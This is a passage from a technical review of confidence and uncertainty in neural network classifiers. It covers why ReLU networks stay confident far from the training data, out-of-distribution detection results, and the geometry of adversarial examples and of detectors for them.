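where v_i is row i of V. If class k has the largest value of v_k · x, its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α, and its softmax probability tends to 1. The theorem requires that no two rows of V are identical, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Ties for the largest value then occur only on a negligible set of rays.

The three-cluster classifier has no ReLU units, so a single region covers the whole plane. The weight rows are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the constants are 0, −8 and −8. At the point (−α, −α), the logits are 0, −4α − 8 and −4α − 8, so the margin is 4α + 8. The margin is 12 when α is 1, 88 when α is 20 (the point P4) and 408 when α is 100. Along the ray through (1, 1), however, B and C stay tied and confidence tends to 1/2. Along the ray through (0, −1), A's lead over B is always 8, and confidence tends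 to about 0.9997.

Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, does not solve this problem. Dividing by 10 lowers the margin from 88 to 8.8 at P4 and from 7.2 to 0.72 at P1, so P4 still looks safer.

Radial basis function networks behave differently. Their logits are weighted sums of similarities to the training examples x_l,

f_k(x) = Σ c_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²),

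where c_kl is a learned weight and γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. As in SNGP, the classes get equal probabilities far from every example. With K classes, Hein and colleagues prove that every probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest example satisfies

r² ≥ (1/γ) ln(C / ln(1 + Kε)),

where C is the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. Suppose the three-cluster classifier instead used one similarity term per class, centred on the cluster, with weight 10 and γ = 1/2. C is then 20, and for ε = 0.01 the distance is 3.6. P4 is 28 from the nearest centre, so its confidence would be almost exactly 1/3.

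### Whether ensembles or normalization help

Disagreement among networks that extrapolate differently might reveal that an input is unfamiliar. Ulmer and Cinà (2020) show in *Know Your Limits* that this disagreement also stops responding to distance. They scale a single input number and keep the others fixed, as might happen if one of a patient's measurements became extreme. They assume that V has no zero entries in the region where the input ends up, so every input number affects every logit there. For an ensemble, this must hold for every member.

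Under these conditions, four uncertainty scores settle at fixed values as the input value grows: softmax confidence, the variance of the class probabilities across networks, the entropy of the average prediction, and the mutual information, the difference that the entropy formula treats as epistemic uncertainty. The intuition, as before, is that each logit gap in the final region either grows steadily or stays constant, so the probabilities converge.

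For a single network, the fixed value is full confidence in one class if no two classes respond equally to the scaled number. For an ensemble, it can be high uncertainty. Suppose that far from the data, three of five networks assign all the probability to class A and the other two assign it all to class B. The average stays at 60% to 40% however far the input moves beyond that. If all five assign it to A, the ensemble's uncertainty is zero. The ensemble's usefulness far from the data therefore depends on whether its members happen to disagree there.

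Ulmer and Cinà illustrated this with two crescent-shaped classes. A single network, a dropout model and an ordinary ensemble all had large open areas of nearly constant uncertainty. These areas were less apparent in an ensemble whose members were trained to be more diverse. The assumption about V failed at only about 6% of the points plotted for a single network, but the scores could keep changing along decision boundaries. The proof covers only continuous inputs and ReLU units, and Ulmer and Cinà left open whether it extends to GELU, a smooth version of ReLU common in language models.

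Transformers also contain layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) uses a theory of very wide networks to prove that one such layer keeps a fully trained network's output bounded at any distance from the training data. On toy problems, the outputs of standard networks grew extremely large outside the training range, and adding one normalization layer prevented this. The result removes the unlimited growth on which Hein and colleagues' proof depends, but a network with bounded output can still be confident. For example, a three-class network whose margin never exceeds 10 can be 99.99% confident arbitrarily far from the training data.

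### Why unfamiliar images often get lower confidence

Pearce and colleagues found that softmax confidence detected unfamiliar images with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.99 in earlier studies, compared with the 0.5 expected if confidence were unrelated to unfamiliarity. Methods designed to capture uncertainty typically added only 0.01 to 0.05. They attribute softmax confidence's performance to two tendencies of trained networks.

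Training tends to push the class weight vectors in the linear head towards equal lengths and spread them as far apart as possible. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is then −1/(K − 1), which gives 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten. Each class's features cluster around its own weight vector, leaving a large low-confidence region between the clusters. Pearce and colleagues prove that this arrangement minimises a standard training loss under simplifying assumptions, and found roughly the same arrangement in trained networks. The weight vectors of related classes, such as dog breeds, pointed in more similar directions.

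To test whether the arrangement matters, they fixed the weight vectors in various positions, trained the rest of a small network on three classes of digits, and used pictures of clothing as unfamiliar inputs. Every version classified about 99.5% of the digits correctly, but only those with evenly spread or freely trained weight vectors had high AUROCs for detecting clothing. Networks that are equally accurate on familiar images can therefore differ greatly in how well they detect unfamiliar ones.

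The other tendency is that deep networks keep the features that distinguish the training classes and discard much of the rest. An unfamiliar image usually has few of these features, or has them in unusual combinations. Its feature vector h then tends to be shorter and to point less directly along any class's weight vector. For evenly spread weight vectors of length 1, Pearce and colleagues approximate the confidence as

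1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−‖h‖ (1/(K − 1) + cos θ))),

where θ is the angle between h and the nearest weight vector. With ten classes, a feature vector of length 10 that points exactly along a weight vector has a confidence of 0.9999. Halving its length lowers this to 0.97, and also halving the cosine lowers it to 0.70. The approximation assumes that h is equally far in angle from all the other weight vectors, so it illustrates the effect and does not predict exact values.

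P4 is misleading on this account because a classifier with two inputs has no features to filter out. P4 is also far away only in that its coordinates are large. Scaling up an image's pixel values makes it brighter, and Pearce and colleagues question whether a very bright digit should count as unfamiliar.

They also searched for counterexamples by training a network on digits shrunk to 9 by 9 black-and-white pixels and running it on about 134 million random patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence in each class were noisy, but all contained shapes that resembled the digit. This supports the filtering explanation for typical inputs. It cannot exclude rare exceptions, because the search covered only about one in 10¹⁶ of the 2⁸¹ possible patterns.

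*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions often move towards a constant, which is roughly the best guess possible without seeing the input. If the classes are equally common, that guess gives each class the same probability. But if 90% of the training examples belong to one class, it gives that class a probability of 90%, so a network can make a confident prediction on an unfamiliar input even when its output has fully reached the constant.

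### Extrapolation and shared features

Classifiers still assign high confidence to many unfamiliar images. To find out why, Pearce and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on each of five datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. The table compares the AUROC of softmax entropy with that of a density fitted to the last layer's features.

| Training images | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
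|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.963 | 0.995 |
| Clothing | 0.887 | 0.985 |
| House numbers | 0.909 | 0.932 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.857 | 0.893 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.806 | 0.825 |
| Average | 0.884 | 0.926 |

They attribute the average improvement of 0.042 to extrapolation, as at P4, and to ambiguous training images, which make low confidence less distinctive. They attribute the remaining shortfall of 0.074 to feature collapse, which was therefore a larger problem on average than extrapolation.

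The average hides a difference between the datasets. For digits and clothing, density made up most of the shortfall left by entropy, so extrapolation or ambiguity was the larger problem. For the three colour datasets, most of the shortfall remained. The calculation assumes that the density estimate is accurate, so any error in that estimate counts as feature collapse, although the researchers tuned it extensively.

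Feature collapse can be severe. When the training classes included ankle boots, one network consistently mapped handwritten digits to the same features as boots and labelled them as boots with high confidence.

Networks with broader training did much better. Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network separately on satellite images, tissue slides, pets, flowers and bean leaves. Average AUROC was 0.995 for entropy and nearly 1 for density. Pretraining probably helped the networks keep more detail, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because these datasets also look very different from one another and the architecture had changed too.

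### Unlimited scaling and bounded pixels

The theorem and these experiments are compatible because they concern different inputs. The theorem lets α grow without limit, but pixel values have a maximum, so an image whose brightest pixel is at half that maximum can be scaled up by at most a factor of two. Pearce and colleagues tested images from other datasets, all within the normal pixel range, and Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to such inputs.

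A limited pixel range does not guarantee low confidence, however. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers. After they clipped the pixel values back into the permitted range, each network still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images. When noise is multiplied by 8.1 and clipped, about 88% of the pixel values are at the maximum. Few cameras produce images like this, although a faulty sensor might.

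The theorem is more relevant to tables of measurements, where values often have no such tight limit. If someone enters a dose in milligrams instead of grams, the number becomes a thousand times larger. Checking that each input is within its permitted range would catch many of these cases without estimating uncertainty.

### Training for low confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues propose a remedy for images in which half of each training batch is noise, and the network learns to give every class the same probability on that noise. They make the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then smoothing the result. In a stronger version, called ACET, they first alter each noise image to make the network as confident as possible, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows average softmax confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10,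 where the lowest possible value is 0.1.

| Test images | Ordinary training | With noise | With altered noise (ACET) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Altered noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

ACET did not reduce accuracy on familiar images, with an error rate of 8.4% compared with 8.9% for ordinary training. House numbers look very different from the training images, and ACET raised the AUROC for detecting them from 0.850 to 0.981, even though the network had seen none in training. It hardly helped with CIFAR-100, whose images resemble the training data more closely, and the AUROC stayed at about 0.85.

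ACET networks are still ReLU networks, so the theorem applies. For the CIFAR-10 network, the median factor by which an image had to be scaled to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 under ordinary training to 45.3 under ACET. After clipping, only 3.4% of the scaled images kept a confidence above 95%, compared with 99.9% of them under ordinary training. For the house-number network, about half of the scaled images kept a confidence above 95% under ACET.

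*Local Support Learning* (2026) uses an example to show why training on unfamiliar examples can leave gaps. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, the unfamiliar training examples lie between 2 and 3, and future inputs can be anywhere from −10 to 10. A classifier that accepts everything below 1.5 makes no training errors. It also accepts every number from −10 to 0, a stretch ten times as long as the familiar range, because no unfamiliar example came from there. In high-dimensional spaces, a set of unfamiliar examples may leave many such regions uncovered.

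### Newer and pretrained networks

*Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) finds that standard models still give very high confidence to some clearly unfamiliar images. Its method reduces this overconfidence by generating artificial unfamiliar samples, including in networks trained on ImageNet. A model can make a minority of such overconfident predictions and still have a good AUROC, because AUROC depends on how most pairs of inputs rank.

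Results for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, vary widely. *Your ViT is Secretly an Image Segmentation Model* (2025) compares systems that label every part of an image, and measures how well low confidence picks out objects from classes absent from training. Scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, from 0 to 100. EoMT, a system built on the pretrained vision transformer DINOv2, scored 89.7. Another system with a vision transformer scored 68.7, and one based on Swin, a different design, scored 56.8. EoMT and the Swin system had similar accuracy on familiar data, so we cannot infer from that accuracy how confidence will behave on unfamiliar data. The gap between the first two systems also suggests that using a vision transformer is not enough to ensure a high score.

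*Explorations of the Softmax Space* (2025) tested a convolutional network on digits and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. It averaged the softmax outputs of correct predictions in each class, then measured how far a new output was from the class average. Outputs for misclassified and unfamiliar examples tended to be farther away. This is consistent with Pearce and colleagues' account, but a distance between softmax outputs cannot detect an input such as P4, whose output is almost identical to that of a typical member of class A.

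### Comparing predictions with the same margin

These studies mostly measure whether confidence is lower on unfamiliar inputs. To test whether a particular model's margin already reflects support from training examples, a study would instead need to check whether predictions with the same margin are wrong more often when they have less support.

*Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) comes close to this test. It measures how near an image's features are to the training data and drops predictions for the lowest-density images. This raised accuracy across several architectures, so support is related to correctness. But low-density images may also tend to have small margins, in which case a margin threshold would remove many of the same errors.

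A tester could separate the two by sorting labelled predictions into narrow groups by logit margin, as Kalita and Singh did in their test of logit displacement, and comparing error rates at different levels of support within each group. Suppose that among predictions with margins between 7 and 8, the better-supported half is wrong 1% of the time and the other half 5%. Support then adds information that the margin lacks. If both halves are wrong 3% of the time, a support score doesn't help at that margin, although it might at others.

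The answer depends on which inputs the tester includes. In the three-cluster example, the point (0.2, −10) has the same margin as P1 (7.2) but almost no support. If the three Gaussian classes are the only ones, both points belong to A with a probability of about 0.999, and support adds practically nothing. If a fourth class is centred at (0.2, −10), almost every prediction there is wrong. Adding pictures of clothing to a digit classifier's test set would have a similar effect. No digit label is correct for them, so any score that detects clothing would appear to predict errors.

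The test should therefore use the inputs the model will receive in practice, such as scans from another hospital that doctors have already labelled. It also needs many inputs, because errors are rare at large margins. At an error rate of 1%, a group of 1,000 predictions contains about ten errors, too few to compare its two halves reliably.

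## Where adversarial examples lie

Unfamiliar inputs usually arise by accident, whereas an attacker chooses an adversarial perturbation to cross a boundary. The attacker starts with an ordinary image that the classifier labels correctly but that lies close to a boundary, and makes a perturbed copy that looks much the same to a person but gets a different label. A warning about the original means that an attack could succeed, while a warning about the copy means that one already has. Researchers disagree about whether the copy lies near a boundary, away from the training data, both or neither.

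### The fragile original and the perturbed copy

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, x and y, and y is 0 for every natural input. Class A is centred at x = 0 and class B at x = 4. A classifier predicts B if x + 10y is above 2. On natural inputs this is the same as the sensible rule x > 2, but the weight on y brings the boundary much closer. The shortest path from the centre of A to the boundary has length 2/√101, or about 0.20, and runs almost entirely in the y direction.

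An attacker who goes just past the boundary lands near (0.02, 0.20). One who goes twice as far reaches (0.04, 0.40), where x + 10y equals 4, the same as at the centre of B. If y is something a person would ignore, such as faint noise, a person would still see an A in both copies. In the table, the logit margin is |x + 10y − 2|, and the measure of support is the distance to the centre of the predicted class.

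| Input | Predicted class | Logit margin | Boundary distance | Distance to class centre, using x and y | Distance to class centre, using only x + 10y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, centre of A | A | 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy just past the boundary | B | about 0 | about 0 | 4.0 | 2 |
| Copy twice as far out | B | 2 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Typical B | B | 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

A user can detect the copy that stops at the boundary by its small margin. The copy farther out has the same margin and boundary distance as a typical B, so the user can detect it only by its lack of support from training examples. Whether this works depends on where the user measures support. If the network's last layer keeps only the sum x + 10y, the copy lands exactly on the centre of B in that layer, and measuring support there would miss it. This is another case of feature collapse, but here an attacker has deliberately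 searched for it.

### Three places where a copy can land

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assume that copies lie off the data manifold, the thin region of input space that natural examples occupy. Their reasoning is that moving along the manifold can change what an image really shows, whereas an adversarial perturbation leaves that unchanged and so must lead off it. They describe three places where a copy might land:

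- **Far from the wrong class's data.** Low density exposes the copy, even if its margin is large.
- **Near the wrong class's data and near the boundary.** Density may look normal, but the classifier's output is uncertain.
- **Near the wrong class's data but far from the boundary.** Density may look normal and the output may be certain, so both signals can fail.

Feinman and colleagues describe the last situation as a pocket in the wrong class's data, a gap surrounded by training examples. A density estimate must be fine enough to show the gap. Their estimate sums exp(−distance²/σ²) over the training examples, where the bandwidth σ sets how far each example's influence reaches. If the nearest examples are at distance 1, each contributes 0.37 when σ is 1, and the gap almost disappears from the estimate. When σ is 0.3, each contributes about 0.00001 and the gap is obvious, but so are the ordinary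 gaps between valid examples. More training data would allow a smaller bandwidth.

### Density and dropout variance

Their detector combines a measure of support with a measure of uncertainty. For an input x with predicted class t, the support is

K(x) = Σ exp(−‖h(x) − h(x_i)‖² / σ²),

where h gives the features in the last hidden layer and the sum runs over the training examples x_i of class t only.

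The detector estimates uncertainty from 50 forward passes with units randomly disabled by dropout. It calculates the variance of each class's probability over the passes and averages these variances. With two classes, if half of the passes give 90% to one class and half give 90% to the other, the variance is 0.16. If every pass gives an even split, the variance is 0, although the input is exactly on the boundary. Dropout variance is therefore only an indirect measure of closeness to a boundary. Feinman and colleagues include it because a model can be more uncertain about one input than another even when both are equally far from their nearest training examples.

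A logistic regression combines the two numbers into one score. Its training data were correctly classified training images, attacked versions of them, and copies with random noise. It was then tested on how well it separated attacked test images from ordinary and noisy ones. The networks classified handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers and CIFAR-10 images.

The attacks differ in how far they move an image. The fast gradient method changes every pixel by the same amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. The iterative method does this in many small steps. Feinman and colleagues ran one version that stops at the first wrong label and another that continues well beyond it. The saliency attack changes the pixels that do most to shift the prediction towards a chosen wrong class, and the version of the Carlini–Wagner attack they used searches for a change to few pixels that causes a misclassification.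 The table gives the detector's AUROC.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 0.906 | 0.722 | 0.890 |
| Iterative, stops at the boundary | 0.972 | 0.811 | 0.821 |
| Iterative, continues | 0.821 | 0.954 | 0.999 |
| Saliency | 0.981 | 0.915 | 0.913 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.979 | 0.922 | 0.928 |
| All attacks | 0.926 | 0.855 | 0.902 |

The combined score did better than density or dropout variance alone. Feinman and colleagues show this with curves and give no AUROC for either signal by itself. The next table gives their CIFAR-10 figures for how each signal changed between an original and its copy.

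| Attack | Copies with higher dropout variance than the original | Copies with lower density than the original |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 75% | 70% |
| Iterative, stops at the boundary | 83% | 76% |
| Iterative, continues | 4% | 99% |
| Saliency | 94% | 92% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 93% | 92% |

When the iterative attack stopped at the boundary, dropout variance and density both usually gave a warning. When it continued past the boundary, the average perturbation was more than four times as long, and almost all the copies had dropout variance no higher than that of their originals, so anyone relying on variance would have trusted the copies more than the real images. Density still fell in 99% of cases, which suggests that the attack had pushed the features past the wrong class's cluster, much as P4 lies past cluster A. Results for the continued attack were more mixed on MNIST, where variance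 rose in 61% of copies and density fell in 91%.

These percentages compare each copy with its own original, which a deployed detector would not have. The AUROCs also depend on training the detector on the same attacks used to test it. None of those attacks was designed to keep density high or dropout variance low, as later attacks on this detector were. The results therefore show only where these particular attacks placed their copies, and other attacks could place them elsewhere.

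### Pockets and tilted boundaries

Explanations of why adversarial examples exist also suggest where to look for them. Szegedy and colleagues, who described adversarial examples in 2013, compared them to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number, although a randomly drawn real number is almost never rational. Similarly, rare pockets of inputs that the network misclassifies might lie close to every image but almost never turn up in a test set. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that this does not explain why a network would learn such a strange rule.

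Tanay and Griffin also criticise Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that adversarial examples result from linear behaviour in high dimensions. If an attacker changes each of n pixels by ε in the most harmful direction, and the average weight has size m, a linear unit's output changes by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels. Tanay and Griffin argue that the unit's output on the unaltered image grows at the same rate. When they enlarged images of threes and sevens from 28 to 200 pixels a side, the change needed to fool a linear classifier looked about as strong as before. They also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. Moving an image to the boundary turns its right half grey, so a person would also find it ambiguous.

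Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that the boundary separates the classes correctly where there are data, but is tilted, so that just outside the manifold it passes close to the data. In the example with x and y, the training inputs never vary in y, so a large weight on y does not reduce the classifier's accuracy. Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt by the angle between a linear classifier's weights and those of a classifier that picks the nearest class centre. In the example this angle is 84°, which reduces the boundary distance from 2 to 2 × cos 84°, or about 0.2. Stronger regularisation, a penalty on large weights, reduced the tilt in their experiments with linear classifiers.

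A related account helps explain why support in the last layer can fail. In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) consider d random training points in d dimensions, each with its own label. The points are at least about √(2d) apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest one tolerates any change up to about half that distance, which is about 39 in 3,072 dimensions. Gao and colleagues prove that for a network that fits all the points, a change whose size does not grow with d is usually enough to change its prediction. The network bases its decision on a small part of each point, and the attacker only has to alter that part. A support check that uses only the altered part will miss that the rest of the input still matches the original.

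### Errors on the data manifold

The assumption that adversarial examples lie off the manifold is hard to test with photographs, because nobody knows exactly where their manifold is. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) therefore used artificial data with a known manifold. The two classes were the surfaces of concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, a ReLU network made no errors on 20 million random test points.

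They then ran an attack that could move a point only along the surface of its own sphere, so the moved point always stayed in its original class. The attack still found errors. Points on the inner sphere were on average 0.18 from the nearest error, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. When they repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

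Gilmer and colleagues prove that tiny error rates are enough to cause this. If a classifier labels a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse normal distribution function. The least favourable arrangement for an attacker puts all the errors in one round cap. In high dimensions almost all of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, whichever pole the cap surrounds, so even a small cap is close to most points. With 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 2.33/22.4 = 0.10. Cutting the error rate to one in ten million only raises the distance to about 0.23. Flawless classification would remove the problem, and a simpler network designed for the task achieved it with unlimited training data. With a million training points, the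 same network again made no errors on 20 million random points but had adversarial examples.

On the spheres, an adversarial copy can have as much natural data around it as its original does, so a check for nearness to any training example would accept it. A check for nearness to training examples of the predicted class could still help if it compared raw inputs, since two random points on the inner sphere are typically 1.41 apart, while random points on different spheres are typically 1.64 apart. But this check will fail in feature space if the network gives the copy the same features as points on the outer sphere.

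Real images are not distributed uniformly on spheres, so this result does not establish how often attacks on photographs stay on the manifold. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) addresses that question by approximating the manifold. Ordinary attacks, which can change the input in any direction, left the manifold. Attacks confined to it also succeeded, and robustness to them was essentially the same as generalization, the ability to classify new examples correctly. An adversarial example on the manifold is thus an ordinary test error found by searching, and more training data should make such errors rarer.

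These papers do not frame their accounts as predictions about the two signals, but the accounts have different consequences for them.

| Explanation | Boundary distance of the original | Support for the copy's wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Rare pockets | Small for nearly every input | Low, unless the density estimate smooths over the pocket |
| Tilted boundary | Small where the boundary runs close to the data | Low in the raw input, possibly high in feature space |
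| Feature compression | Small compared with the distance between examples | High in the features the network uses, low in the rest |
| Errors on the manifold | Small for most inputs, even at tiny error rates | Possibly high in feature space, although the copy belongs to another class |

All four explanations account for how an accurate classifier can have fragile originals, so finding more such originals would not decide between them. They differ on where the adversarial copy lies. Gao and colleagues say the field has reached no consensus, and more than one explanation may apply to the same network.

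### Boundaries around copies

Feinman and colleagues used dropout variance as an indirect sign of a nearby boundary. *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* (He, Li and Song, 2018) measured the distance to the boundary directly. It searched along 1,000 random orthogonal directions from each CIFAR-10 image, and 1,568 from each handwritten digit, and recorded how far away the predicted label changed and which class it changed to.

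For copies made by an attack that stops as soon as the label changes, a tiny step in most directions led back to the original class. If the boundary were flat, at most half of the directions could lead back, so it must bend around these copies. A majority vote over slightly perturbed versions of a copy therefore often restores the correct label. Cao and Gong proposed this defence, which correctly labelled 95% of such copies on handwritten digits and 71% on CIFAR-10.

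He and colleagues then designed an attack, OptMargin, that keeps the altered copy away from the decision boundary. It looks for a small change that makes the classifier mislabel both the copy and 19 slightly shifted versions of it. The average change on CIFAR-10 grew from 0.82 to 1.13 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, which is still tiny. The majority vote now correctly labeled only 1% of the altered handwritten digits and 5% of the altered CIFAR-10 images.

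The regions around the new copies still differed from those around ordinary images. Steps in random directions changed the copies' labels at shorter distances than those of unattacked images, though on handwritten digits no simple distance threshold separated the two groups. He and colleagues trained a small network to tell the two groups apart, using the sorted distances and the shares of directions that led to the most common neighbouring class, the top two and the top three. The table gives its error rates for normally trained classifiers.

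| Data | Attack used to train the detector | False alarms | Missed copies, attack that stops at the boundary | Missed copies, OptMargin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Stops at the boundary | 1.0% | 1.0% | 74.1% |
| MNIST | OptMargin | 9.6% | 0.6% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Stops at the boundary | 5.3% | 3.2% | 56.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | OptMargin | 8.4% | 7.4% | 5.3% |

The area around an adversarial copy contains useful information, but a detector trained on copies at the boundary misses most of those slightly deeper inside the wrong class. Copies made with the fast gradient method lay farther from any boundary than these. Even a detector trained on them missed 33% on CIFAR-10, with 20% false alarms. On a small set of ImageNet photographs, it missed 41%, with 39% false alarms, which is little better than guessing. The search was also slow, taking up to about 70 seconds per image.

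Even a search for the shortest path out of the wrong class could overestimate an adversarial example's distance to the decision boundary. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) reports that the fast gradient method was much less effective at measuring boundary distance away from the training data, where the gradients almost vanish. An adversarial example there could seem far from a boundary only because the attack failed to find one.

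### Why random noise misses a nearby boundary

Random steps work on copies right at the boundary but are poor at revealing fragile originals. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, put a limit on how often such steps cross a nearby boundary. Suppose that a flat boundary lies at distance ε from an input with n numbers, and that someone adds noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ, where δ is at least ε. The probability that the label changes is at most

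½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

The upper limit on the probability that random noise moves an input across the boundary shrinks quickly as the number of dimensions, n, grows, because a random step spreads its length over all n directions. For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072. Noise up to twice the boundary distance moves the image across with a probability below 1 in 10^191. For noise up to ten times the distance, the probability is at most about one in ten million.

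Sutton and colleagues tested this by training networks to distinguish pairs of classes. For every image on which an attack succeeded, they drew 2,000 random perturbations at each of several sizes and recorded whether any changed the label. The table gives medians across class pairs for test images.

| Data | Images an attack could flip | Of these, flipped by noise up to 2 times as large | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
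|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 41% |
| Clothing | 53% | 0.1% | 13% | 57% |
| Traffic signs | 77% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36% |

For two networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, attacks succeeded on 94% and 97% of images, but noise up to ten times as large changed the predictions on only 2.5% and 1.4% of those images. An image that passes thousands of noise tests may therefore still be very close to a decision boundary. Training on noisy images barely reduced the success of attacks and made the networks less accurate.

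The 41% figure for CIFAR-10 is far higher than the formula predicts. With 2,000 attempts per image, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of success, noise should flip about one image in 5,000. One possible reason is that the attack overestimated the distance to the boundary. If the true distance were half as long, about one random step in 350 would cross a flat boundary, and 2,000 attempts would nearly always include a crossing. Another possible reason is that the boundary is close in many directions instead of one.

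### Many directions to a boundary

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found evidence of many such directions. For 100 correctly classified images, they searched for the smallest change that flips the label, then for the smallest one at right angles to it, and so on up to 50 directions. They also measured the distance to the decision boundary along random mixtures of the directions found so far.

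The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as Paiton and colleagues added directions, and in most mixtures of directions the boundary was not much farther away than along the individual directions. For normally trained networks, even changes along the fiftieth direction were hard to see in images. Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples fill large connected regions near natural images, which contradicts the idea that they lie in isolated pockets. The search may have missed shorter routes to the boundary. The distances also cover only directions that reached a boundary before a pixel left its permitted range. For normally trained networks, as few as 40% of directions did.

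Fifty directions are still few among 3,072. On average, they contain 50/3,072 of a random step's squared length, so the step's component in them is about 13% as long as the whole step. To move as far in those directions as a step chosen within them, a random step would need to be roughly eight times as long. This fits the sizes at which Sutton and colleagues' noise began to change the predicted classes of many CIFAR-10 images, although the two groups studied different networks.

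Adversarial training made the decision boundary flatter and more distant. Boundary distance and curvature depended much more on the training method than on the architecture or accuracy. Test accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how fragile a network's predictions on the original inputs are.

### Confident regions without training data

The regions of input space in which a network is confident may be far larger than those that natural images occupy. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all inputs to which a network gives a particular class with at least 90% confidence. They sampled it by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the confidence was high enough. They then estimated the number of dimensions over which the samples spread as

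(Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²,

where λ_j is the variance of the samples in each principal direction. Equal variance in ten directions and none elsewhere gives 10.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the set of inputs confidently assigned to a class had an estimated 3,060 or so dimensions out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of a class. Samples from the set looked like noise to a person. Salvatore and colleagues argue that such a set fills so much of the input space that every image lies close to every class. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had confident sets with fewer dimensions, and random images lay farther from these sets. The confident sets of the most robust networks still had about 250 dimensions. Some samples from these networks' lowest-dimensional classes looked like real horses, dogs or deer.

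The estimate depends partly on the method. Every search starts from random noise, which varies in all 3,072 dimensions, so if a short search is enough, the samples keep most of that variation. The number of dimensions and the distance from noise are therefore not independent evidence. The 90% confidence threshold is also a stricter test for robust networks than for standard ones, which reach it routinely. Robust networks rarely do, since they typically give only 60% to 70% confidence even to images they classify correctly.

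A support check on raw pixels would probably reject the noise samples, since they look nothing like natural images. An attacked photograph is harder to reject because it lies very close to an ordinary one, and the attacker may already have changed the features that a support check uses.

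## Do the two signals survive an attacker who targets them?

Feinman and colleagues tested their detector on attacks that only had to change the label. An adaptive attacker, who knows about the detector, can also look for a change to the input that keeps the detector's score normal. This is a harder test for both signals. Some attackers want a system to accept a wrong label. Others leave every label unchanged and alter only the confidence, so that a user trusts wrong predictions or sends correct ones for review.

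### Ten detectors and an attacker who knows them

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detectors from seven papers, including Feinman and colleagues' density and dropout-variance detectors. They considered attackers who didn't know a detector was in place, those who knew the method but not the trained detector, and those who knew everything about it. They measured distortion, the average straight-line distance between an original image and its altered copy. The table shows how much distortion an attacker with full knowledge needed.

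| Detector | Data | Distortion with no detector | Distortion to evade the detector | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| Separate network that inspects the image | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| Separate network that inspects hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |

Kernel density did make attacks on MNIST harder, because people begin to notice changes to the digit at a distortion of 3.81. Carlini and Wagner suggest that it helped because the detector is effectively a nearest-neighbour classifier that works on the network's features, and earlier work had found that a very similar method helps to defend MNIST. However, an attacker without the detector's own data succeeded with the same distortion by building a substitute density estimate from a separate 5% of the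 training images.

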